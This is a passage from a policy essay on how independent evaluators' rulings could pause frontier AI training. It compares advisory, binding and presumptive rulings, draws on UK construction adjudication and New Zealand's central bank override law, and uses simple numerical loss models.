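If half of the models are dangerous, even the poor evaluator improves on the developer's judgment, though pausing every model would be better for the public. If only one in ten is dangerous, the poor evaluator does more harm than good, because most of the models it stops are safe. Binding rulings would then be worth having only if it were right more than 72% of the time.

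Nobody knows how accurate AI evaluators are, though they are probably more reliable on hacking than on the pace of AI research. The objection is therefore a good reason to limit binding rulings to thresholds that evaluators can test reliably, or to let the rulings expire unless renewed. It is a weaker reason to have no binding rulings at all, particularly if a missed danger would do much more harm than in this illustration.

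### Private evaluators with a veto

If a ruling could stop a multibillion-dollar training run, the developer would have much more reason to pressure the evaluator. It could threaten to sue, hire away the evaluator's best staff or choose a more lenient firm next time. Anthropic's draft bill would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. This would rule out the crudest kind of bribe, but an evaluator could still worry about being rehired. The polluting factories in Gujarat apparently got false readings without paying for each one.

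Credit ratings show what can happen when a private opinion gains legal force. From 1975, US regulators tied many financial rules to the ratings of a few approved agencies, which were usually paid by the bond issuers they rated. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Faulty models and an unexpected fall in house prices contributed to this, as well as the payments. But in 2010 Congress told federal agencies to stop relying on credit ratings in their rules.

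Supporters of private evaluation think it can work under government supervision. Policy Gradients, a newsletter on AI policy, praised the FRONTIER Act for using specialists' expertise, capacity and competitive incentives while the Commerce Department licensed them. But competition helps only if evaluators compete to be accurate. Under the July version, each developer would have chosen its own verification organisation, so evaluators might have competed to please developers instead. The bill did require GAO to report every year on these organisations' independence from the AI industry.

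*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise and oversee private certifiers, and that developers who choose to join get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Government oversight means a certifier could lose its authorisation. But because joining is optional, a developer could leave if the certifier became so strict that the legal protection was no longer worth it.

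The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that the government could do the assessments itself. There are only about five frontier developers, and the institute thinks a public team might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, so the question of who should do the assessments is becoming urgent.

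#### No court above the evaluator

The Administrative Procedure Act's duty to give reasons doesn't apply to a private evaluator acting under a contract. A developer that disagreed with a ruling could go to court or arbitration, where the main question would usually be whether the evaluator had followed the contract. The evaluator might not have to respond to the developer's evidence. People who thought a ruling was too lenient would have even less recourse, because they would have no contract to enforce.

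Congress might not be able to solve this by giving private rulings the force of law. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. The Court objected that this was "not even delegation to an official or an official body, presumptively disinterested". In 2025 it upheld a telephone subsidy scheme that a private company helped to run, because the Federal Communications Commission kept control of the decisions. A law that gave a private evaluator the final say over a developer would therefore invite a constitutional challenge. It would be much safer to have the evaluator report to an official, who would then decide.

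### Rivals who are not bound

A contract or charter binds only the company that adopts it, so its rivals may continue when it pauses. This is why Anthropic no longer promises to pause alone. The objection to pausing alone applies more strongly to binding rulings than to advisory ones, because a binding ruling would force a developer to stop even if it could see its rivals getting ahead.

A public law can bind every developer within its reach at once. Before he introduced his bill, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, welcomed the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but argued that the law should require them at all companies. A US law would still not stop a company from training a model in China. It could keep that model out of American products, but this would not reduce the danger if the model escaped human control or helped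 someone build a weapon. To be effective against foreign rivals, a binding domestic ruling needs either an international agreement behind it or a domestic lead large enough that developers lose little by pausing.

### What a public authority can and cannot fix

A public authority has legal duties that a private evaluator lacks. Its officials don't depend on the developer for income, and a court can examine their reasons. If Congress gives it the power, the authority can also order a company to hand over evidence, which a private evaluator can only request. A public authority therefore avoids most of the worries about a private veto and, within one country, the problem of rivals that aren't bound by the rulings.

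Binding rulings don't make the science any better. An official who relies on the same uncertain tests will make many of the same mistakes, and a hearing corrects a mistake only if someone has better evidence. The authority also needs enough qualified staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* raises this problem with the July version of the bill.

Politics can distort a public ruling as well. The Center for American Progress argues that the Trump administration's supposedly voluntary reviews of AI models already amount to a licensing system, although the president's June order disclaims one. In Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), five Democratic senators called the administration's oversight unpredictable and its standards for judging national security risk opaque. A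 developer that had to obey rulings like these would not face a profit-seeking judge, but it couldn't tell in advance what would count as a dangerous model. The public couldn't tell whether officials had cleared a model on the evidence or as a favour.

Kydland and Prescott were also writing about governments, not companies. An official who has promised to halt any model above a threshold may be tempted to break that promise if the model belongs to the country's leading AI company and a halt would hurt the stock market just before an election. Making rulings public law would take the decision away from the developer but leave the official with a similar temptation. Congress could reduce that temptation by putting the criteria for a halt in the statute and requiring officials to publish the evaluator's finding before they decide.

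## Presumptive rulings that stand until a neutral reviewer lifts them

A presumptive ruling requires the developer to stop immediately but lets it take its evidence to a neutral reviewer, who can lift the pause. The developer therefore can't simply ignore a correct ruling, as it could if rulings were advisory, and it has a way to challenge a mistaken one, which a binding ruling wouldn't give it. No frontier developer has agreed to such an arrangement, but the British construction industry has used a similar one since 1998. New Zealand's central bank law offers another way to allow overrides without making them easy.

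### The main rules

In the earlier hypothetical, a developer is halfway through training when its evaluator reports that the model has crossed a pause threshold. Under a presumptive ruling, the executives stop the run that day and save a copy of the model so they can later resume from the same point. They can still test the saved copy, work on its safeguards, and use the idle computers for models the ruling doesn't cover. The ruling has to cover anything built from the saved copy, or the developer could continue the same training under a new name.

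Training stays paused throughout the dispute. If it continued, the developer would benefit from delay and might finish the model before the reviewer decided. The pause gives the developer a reason to hand over its evidence promptly. A model already on sale needs a milder rule, because customers depend on it. The developer could keep serving existing customers but not add capabilities or new users until the review ended, unless the evaluator found an immediate danger.

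The developer has the burden of proving that the model is below the threshold, so the pause stays if the evidence is evenly balanced. This makes sense because the developer holds most of the evidence, and results it withholds from the reviewer can't help its case. Delaware courts put a similar burden on directors with a conflict of interest. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would instead have made the Commerce Secretary justify a stop order.

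The reviewer must have no stake in whether the ruling stands, which excludes anyone who owns the developer's shares or hopes for work from the developer or the evaluator. A panel of three might work, with two specialists in testing AI models and a chair experienced in running hearings. Neither side should choose the panel, so an arbitration body could appoint it if a contract creates the review. If a statute creates it instead, the reviewer would probably have to be a public official whose decision a court could examine.

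The reviewer decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, not whether the evaluator acted reasonably. A careful evaluator can reach a reasonable conclusion that later evidence disproves, and a reviewer who checked only for reasonableness would let the mistake stand. The contract or statute should state in advance how strong the developer's evidence must be and exclude challenges to the threshold itself. A developer that thinks a threshold is too strict can argue for changing it, but only for future models.

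A deadline protects the developer from a slow reviewer, who could otherwise block the model indefinitely without ever making a decision. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the pause should continue for a short fixed period while a substitute decides. If the pause ended at the deadline instead, the developer could escape it by sending the reviewer more documents than they could read in time.

The reviewer and the evaluator see all the evidence and must keep it confidential. The public sees the outcome and the reasons. After hearing from the developer, the reviewer decides what to redact.

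### Construction adjudication

A main contractor that owes a subcontractor money gains from a slow dispute because it keeps the money in the meantime. Before the 1990s reforms, a British subcontractor could wait years for a decision because many contracts barred arbitration until the whole project was complete. Parliament responded with the *Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996*, which gives either party to a construction contract the right to a quick decision from an adjudicator.

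Either party can give notice of a dispute at any time. The contract must provide a timetable that aims to appoint an adjudicator and send them the dispute within seven days of the notice. The adjudicator then has 28 days to decide. The party that brought the dispute can allow up to 14 more days, and any longer extension needs both parties' agreement. The adjudicator must act impartially but may investigate the facts and the law without waiting for the parties to raise them. The decision binds both parties until a court or an arbitrator finally decides the dispute or the parties settle it, so a contractor that loses must pay even if it goes on to contest the decision.

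The first court case on these rules was *Macob Civil Engineering Ltd v. Morrison Construction Ltd* (1999). An adjudicator had awarded Macob, a subcontractor on a shopping development in Wales, about £302,000 from Morrison, the main contractor. Morrison refused to pay, arguing that the decision was invalid because the adjudicator had not let the parties comment on some of the points he decided. The judge, John Dyson, held that the decision was binding even while Morrison challenged it, because otherwise a losing party could avoid paying just by alleging unfairness. He accepted that many people would call the timetable "unreasonably tight, and likely to result in injustice", but Parliament had chosen speed and left the courts to correct mistakes later.

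An AI developer could always allege that its evaluator was biased or had ignored important results. If the allegation alone lifted the pause, every presumptive ruling would in practice be advisory. Complaints about the evaluator's conduct should therefore go to the reviewer with the rest of the dispute, while training stays paused.

Dyson suggested that the rule might be different if an adjudicator decided a dispute that nobody had referred to them, and losing parties have often relied on this exception. In King, Cope and Churcher's *Adjudication Update* (2026), the adjudicator Jonathan Cope reports that parties challenged his authority in 21 of his 39 cases that didn't end early. In 13 of those, they denied that he could hear the dispute at all. He resigned from three of the 13 and rejected the challenge outright in nine. In February 2026, Irwin Mitchell's *First adjudication enforcement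 refusal in 2026* described a court's refusal to enforce a decision worth about £2 million, because the losing company had a realistic case that the contract giving the adjudicator authority did not exist. A developer might similarly argue that a model is too different from the one named in its agreement for the evaluator to rule on it. The agreement should therefore use a broad definition of the models it covers, and the pause should stay in force while the reviewer settles any argument about that definition.

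#### How well it works

Nazzini and Godhe (2024), in *2024 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom*, surveyed ten bodies that nominate adjudicators and 166 people who work in the field. The nominating bodies received 2,264 disputes in the year to April 2024, the most on record. Few of the disputes seem to go on to court or arbitration. Of the individuals surveyed, 52% said that none of their adjudicated disputes had done so in the past year, and another 18% said that fewer than 5% had.

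This is good evidence that people obey the decisions, but weaker evidence that the decisions are right. A company might accept a mistaken decision because a court case would cost more than the mistake. The respondents, reached mostly through professional networks, may also think well of a system that provides much of their work.

The courts generally enforce the decisions when a party refuses to comply. Nazzini and Godhe found that the court enforced the adjudicator's decision in full in 77% of 219 reported enforcement judgments since October 2011. The losing parties in these disputes thought they had a chance, so the rate for all decisions is probably higher. A presumptive ruling would need similar support from the courts, which a contract with a private evaluator might not provide.

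| | Construction adjudication | Presumptive threshold ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the first decision? | An adjudicator who hears both parties | An evaluator who tests the model |
| What happens during the dispute? | The loser pays | The developer pauses |
| Who can reverse the decision? | A court or arbitrator | A neutral reviewer |
| What if the first decision is wrong? | The winner repays the money, if it still can | The developer has lost time |
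| What if nobody had to obey it yet? | The subcontractor might go out of business | The developer might cause serious harm |

An adjudicator is already neutral between the parties, so the industry can tolerate slow court review of the decision. An AI evaluator tests the model and then defends its own findings, so prompt independent review matters more. The case for obeying first is also stronger for AI. A contractor can usually recover money it should not have paid, and a developer that paused training unnecessarily can resume from a saved copy, but ignoring a correct ruling on an AI model could lead to a catastrophe that nobody can undo.

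### An override that costs something

Central banking has a related problem. A government can briefly raise output by letting prices rise faster than people expect. But people come to expect it and demand higher wages in advance, so the country ends up with inflation and no extra output. This is another case of the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described. One solution is to hand the decision to an independent central bank that dislikes inflation more than the public does. But such a bank will do too little to help in a severe slump.

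In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann showed that a government could do better by keeping the power to override the central bank, provided it would lose something by using that power. Suppose the government would lose 3 units from an override, perhaps through reduced public trust. In a normal year it would gain only 1 from looser policy, so it leaves the bank alone, and people who know this expect low inflation. In a severe slump it would gain 10 from an override if the bank did nothing. The bank foresees this and loosens its policy until the government would gain no more than 3 by overriding it.

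The government in Lohmann's model therefore never overrules the bank, as Debelle and Fischer explain in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be*. The threat is enough to make the bank respond more strongly to large shocks. According to Mihov and Sibert's *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees* (2002), Lohmann showed that this arrangement is better than an independent bank with the public's own preferences. It is also better than a bank that nobody can override and that dislikes inflation more than the public does.

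#### New Zealand's central bank law

Mihov and Sibert cite New Zealand as a real attempt at something like Lohmann's solution, although its law came three years before her paper. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989 made stable prices the bank's primary goal. *Legislating for independence*, in Te Ara, the country's official encyclopedia, calls the reform "Muldoon-proofing" the bank, after Robert Muldoon, a former prime minister who had tightly controlled economic policy.

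The government kept the power to override that goal. A minister can have the Governor-General order the bank to pursue a different economic goal for up to 12 months (New Zealand Legislation, 2016). The minister must publish the order and lay it before Parliament as soon as practicable. The bank's existing inflation targets then lapse, and the minister and the bank's governor have 30 days to set new ones. Unless the government extends the order, which it can do for up to a year at a time, the order expires and the original goal returns.

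The law sets no penalty for an override, but publicity discourages one, since investors and voters would learn at once that the government had given up on stable prices. No New Zealand government appears to have used the power. That fits Lohmann's prediction, though it could equally mean that the political damage would be too great or that no crisis has been bad enough. A 2018 amendment, published on New Zealand Legislation, kept the power when it gave monetary policy to a committee.

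Another provision stops New Zealand's government from getting the same result quietly. The minister can direct the bank to buy or sell foreign currency, which could affect inflation. If the governor thinks a direction conflicts with the bank's economic goal, the bank can refuse it unless the government issues a public override order. An AI developer can also get around a ruling quietly, for example by redefining the threshold or moving the work to a model the ruling doesn't cover. A rule modelled on New Zealand's would treat each of these as an override.

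The New Zealand override also lets the minister change the bank's goal but not the inflation figures. A developer that continues after an adverse ruling usually disputes the finding, even if its real reason is that a pause would cost too much. It would be more honest for the developer to take any factual dispute to the reviewer and use a priced override only to say publicly that it accepts the finding but will continue anyway.

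#### Where the comparison with central banks breaks down

In Lohmann's model, the government wants what the public wants but is tempted to break its promises. A developer's aims differ from the public's, so the penalty for an override must both discourage casual overrides and make up for the harm that the developer would not bear.

The bank in the model also makes concessions to avoid an override, which is useful in monetary policy, where the bank is choosing how much help to give. But an evaluator that softened its finding to avoid an override would be misreporting the facts. An evaluator should therefore have no stake in whether the developer overrides it, and nobody should count overrides against it when deciding whether to rehire it.

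Mihov and Sibert doubt that Lohmann's solution works as well in practice. A government can't precisely set the penalty for an override, and people will disagree about what counts as an emergency, so an opportunistic government might override the bank in ordinary times. The same objections apply to AI thresholds, and the earlier illustration shows roughly how precisely the penalty would need to be set.

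### Setting the charge

In that illustration, the developer gains 4 units from continuing and bears a tenth of a harm of 1,000 units, so it would accept up to a 4% chance of harm, while the public's limit is 0.5%. Suppose the developer must now pay a charge of 3.5 units to override an adverse ruling.

| Risk of the harm | Developer's gain before the charge | Gain after the charge | Developer's choice |
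|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3.8 | +0.3 | Override |
| 0.5% | 3.5 | 0 | Indifferent |
| 1% | 3.0 | −0.5 | Pause |

The charge makes the developer's risk limit the same as the public's. It should equal what the developer would gain from continuing at the risk where the public is indifferent. Here that risk is 0.5%, so the charge is 4 − 100 × 0.005 = 3.5.

The charge also makes an override more informative. A developer would pay to continue only if it believed the risk was below 0.5%, so outsiders could infer that belief from an override.

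The developer can pay a charge of 3.5 before anything goes wrong. This is an advantage over making it pay for the harm afterwards, which could cost more than the company owns. The money should go to a public fund, because the evaluator would profit from adverse rulings if it received the charge.

#### What the regulator would need to know

Someone has to estimate the public's benefit and the possible harm to find the 0.5% limit, and then estimate the developer's own gain and its share of the harm. Small mistakes in the charge matter because the developer bears so little of the harm. If the charge were 3 instead of 3.5, the developer would continue at any risk up to 1%. At 4, it would never override, even when the evaluator was plainly wrong.

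The developer knows its expected gain better than anyone and has a reason to understate it. If it persuaded the regulator that the gain was 3, the regulator would set the charge at 2.5, and the developer would continue at any risk up to 1.5%. The gain could also change quickly. If a rival had a setback and the gain rose to 6, the developer could continue at any risk up to 2.5% under a charge of 3.5.

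The right charge in this example is seven-eighths of everything the developer hopes to gain before any harm. California's maximum fine of $1 million would have little effect on its decision. Even the right charge wouldn't stop executives who had convinced themselves that a 1% risk was 0.2%, because they would pay it and continue. The charge would give them a reason to check their estimate first, but a neutral reviewer is better placed to find the error.

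### Comparing the designs

The illustration can also be used to compare advisory, binding and presumptive rulings. Suppose an evaluator rules that a model has crossed the threshold. The ruling is right with probability q, in which case the risk is 1%. If the ruling is wrong, the risk is 0.1%.

As before, continuing at a 1% risk leaves the public worse off by 5, while pausing at a 0.1% risk gives up a net benefit of 4.

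With no charge, the developer always overrides an advisory ruling, because it gains 3 or 3.9 by continuing. The public then loses 5 whenever the ruling was right, for an average loss of 5q. Under a binding ruling, the developer always pauses, and the public loses 4 whenever the ruling was wrong, for an average of 4(1 − q).

Under a presumptive ruling, the developer asks for a review every time, because a review can't leave it worse off. Suppose the reviewer reaches the right answer 85% of the time. The public then suffers each kind of loss in 15% of the cases where it could occur, so the average loss is 0.15 × [5q + 4(1 − q)], or 0.15(4 + q).

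| Average loss to the public | Evaluator right 40% of the time | Evaluator right 80% of the time | Evaluator right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory, developer decides | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.75 |
| Binding | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Presumptive, reviewer right 85% of the time | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Advisory, neutral agency right 85% of the time | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

A binding ruling is better than an advisory one once the evaluator is right more than 44% of the time. It is better than a presumptive one only above about 82%, because a reviewer who is less accurate than the evaluator overturns too many correct rulings. If the reviewer were right only 70% of the time, the second threshold would fall to 65%.

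A more practical advantage of presumptive rulings is that their average loss in this example hardly changes with the evaluator's accuracy. Nobody yet knows how accurate AI evaluators are, so a design that works about equally well with good and bad ones is safer than one that depends on a good one. Presumptive rulings do depend on a good reviewer, though, and the 85% figure for the reviewer is only an assumption. A reviewer who relied on the same flawed tests as the evaluator would repeat many of the evaluator's mistakes.

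The table also shows why advice can be enough for a neutral agency. An agency that listens to its advisers, decides for itself and is right 85% of the time produces the same average loss as a presumptive ruling, because someone without a stake in the outcome decides in both cases. The FDA's treatment of new drugs looks like a presumptive ruling, since a drug stays off the market until the sponsor proves its case. The advisory committee can merely advise because the sponsor can't override anyone. The FDA may not be right 85% of the time, though, particularly when politicians intervene.

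#### How strong the developer's evidence must be

The same losses suggest a standard of proof. The reviewer should lift the pause only if the expected loss from continuing is smaller than the expected loss from pausing. With losses of 5 and 4, the chance that the evaluator was right must be below 44%. The developer would have to show that the evaluator was somewhat more likely wrong than right.

If continuing after a correct ruling lost 50 instead of 5, the reviewer should lift the pause only if the ruling had less than about a 7% chance of being correct. The standard should therefore vary by threshold. The developer should have to provide stronger evidence when the threshold concerns help with building biological weapons than when it concerns a danger that is easier to contain.

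#### A deposit for each review

The reviewer sometimes makes mistakes, so the developer can improve its chances of getting a pause lifted by challenging every ruling, even those it knows are correct. Requiring a deposit that the developer loses if the reviewer upholds the pause would discourage this.

Suppose the developer knows the true risk and the deposit is 1 unit. If the ruling is right, the developer has a 15% chance of gaining 3 and an 85% chance of losing its deposit, so it expects to lose 0.4 and doesn't ask for a review. If the ruling is wrong, it has an 85% chance of gaining 3.9, so a challenge is well worth the risk. When the evaluator is right 80% of the time, the public's average loss falls from 0.72 to 0.12. The loss doesn't fall if the developer knows no more than the evaluator, because the developer would still challenge every ruling.

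A regulator can set the deposit much less precisely than the charge for an override. In this example, any deposit between about 0.5 and 22 would deter hopeless challenges without deterring good ones, whereas lowering the charge from 3.5 to 3 doubled the risk at which the developer would continue. A regulator that knew little about the developer's finances could therefore still use Lohmann's idea by requiring a deposit for the review instead of charging for the override.

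### Delay

The public loses something from a mistaken pause even if the reviewer later lifts it. Suppose the 4 units lost to a mistaken pause build up evenly over a year, and the evaluator is right 80% of the time. Without a deposit, a 28-day review would raise the average loss under a presumptive ruling from 0.72 to about 0.77. A 42-day review would raise it to 0.80, the same as under a binding ruling, and a 75-day review to 0.86. If the evaluator were right only half the time, presumptive rulings would still be much better than binding ones, with an average loss of about 1 even with a 75-day review, compared with 2 under a binding ruling.

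Construction adjudicators often need more than 28 days. In Nazzini and Godhe's survey, only 16% of respondents said their cases typically finished in that time. Another 48% said 29 to 42 days, and 32% said 43 to 75. Most blamed the complexity of the dispute, but 24% said the parties' behaviour was the main factor. One quantity surveyor complained that adjudicators, fearing accusations of unfairness, let parties make extra submissions.

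A dispute about a frontier model would probably be harder to resolve than an ordinary payment dispute. The survey's figures on fees imply that an adjudicator typically spends 34 to 47 hours on a case, and a panel reviewing an AI model might spend that long understanding the tests. The panel could save time by getting background information from the developer before training begins and by following the model throughout its development.

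The rule for extending deadlines in construction adjudication would transfer well. The party that brings the dispute, who is usually waiting for money, can give the adjudicator two extra weeks without the other side's consent. In an AI dispute, the developer asks for the review and is waiting to resume training, so it could decide whether giving the reviewer more time was worth the delay. The evaluator shouldn't be able to prolong the pause simply by asking for more time.

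Strict deadlines also encourage parties to exploit procedural mistakes. The most common claims in the survey were "smash and grab" claims, in which a contractor demands the full amount, whatever the work was worth, because the other side failed to send the right notice on time. An AI developer might try to have a pause lifted because the evaluator filed a reply a day late. The reviewer should be able to excuse a late document, since a missed deadline doesn't make a model safer.

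A developer could also spend months preparing its case and then leave a small evaluator only a few weeks to answer. A limit on the length of submissions would help. King and colleagues describe an existing simplified procedure for small construction claims that requires each submission to fit into a single ring binder.

### Soft reviewers

The 85% figure applies to a reviewer who makes both kinds of mistake equally often. A reviewer who favoured the developer could do much more damage. When the evaluator is right 80% of the time, a reviewer who lifted more than a fifth of the correct rulings would leave the public worse off than having no review, even if they lifted every mistaken one. A strict reviewer does less harm. One who wrongly lifted 5% of the correct rulings and wrongly upheld 30% of the mistaken ones would bring the average loss down to 0.44. This is another reason to put the burden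 of proof on the developer, since a reviewer who is unsure would then lean towards the less harmful mistake.

Parties to construction disputes generally obey adjudicators' rulings but still worry about bias. King and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 40% of users had suspected at least once that an adjudicator favoured one side. Most of those who had pointed to the adjudicator's relationship with a party or its representatives. These suspicions don't prove bias, and losing parties have a reason to suspect the adjudicator. Formal complaints are rare. Nazzini and Godhe counted 12 in a year, of which the nominating bodies had upheld one.

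Parties also try to influence who decides. In a 2025 case that King and colleagues describe, a company made a false statement about a conflict of interest on its form requesting an adjudicator. The court held that the adjudicator had no authority to decide the dispute, so the company lost the benefit of the procedure. An AI developer that invents a conflict when asking to exclude a strict reviewer should also lose something, such as its deposit and its right to a second review.

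This problem is harder to avoid in AI because experts are scarce. The nominating bodies in the construction survey listed 791 adjudicators in total, though many people appear on more than one list. Far fewer people could review a dispute about a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a developer or know people who do. An appointing body could draw from specialists in related fields such as computer security and biology, and assign cases at random. It could also bar reviewers from working for any frontier developer for a few years afterwards, if it paid them enough to accept the restriction.

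A reviewer may also be lenient because the people at risk are much less likely to challenge a decision than the company is, as with the FDA. The evaluator should therefore have the same right of appeal as the developer, and the pause should continue during a short period for filing an appeal. Someone other than the developer should be able to ask for a review when an evaluator clears a model.

### Secrecy

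Construction adjudication is mostly private. In a survey by King's College London (2022), 58% of respondents thought adjudicators' decisions should stay unpublished, while 30% favoured publishing them with redactions, as Singapore does. Privacy is understandable when two companies disagree about a bill, but it hides patterns, such as an adjudicator nearly always ruling for the same kind of company.

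The case for privacy is weaker when the dispute concerns a danger to the public. The reviewer should publish every decision, including the threshold, the result and the main reasons. Researchers could then check each reviewer's record against later events, as they could with an evaluator's record.

Some evidence will have to stay secret from the public, but the evaluator still needs to see anything the developer shows the reviewer, or the reviewer will hear only one side. British courts apply a similar principle to construction adjudicators. King and colleagues explain that a court may refuse to enforce a decision if the adjudicator relied on a point the parties had no chance to address.

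If the evidence is too sensitive to share with the evaluator's whole staff, a few cleared specialists could examine it on the developer's premises. The developer may refuse even that, but then it can't use the evidence to end the pause.

The developer might also show the reviewer only its favourable results. The reviewer should be able to demand complete test records and question the staff who ran the tests. If the developer turns out to have hidden an important result, the pause should resume automatically until a new panel has heard the case.
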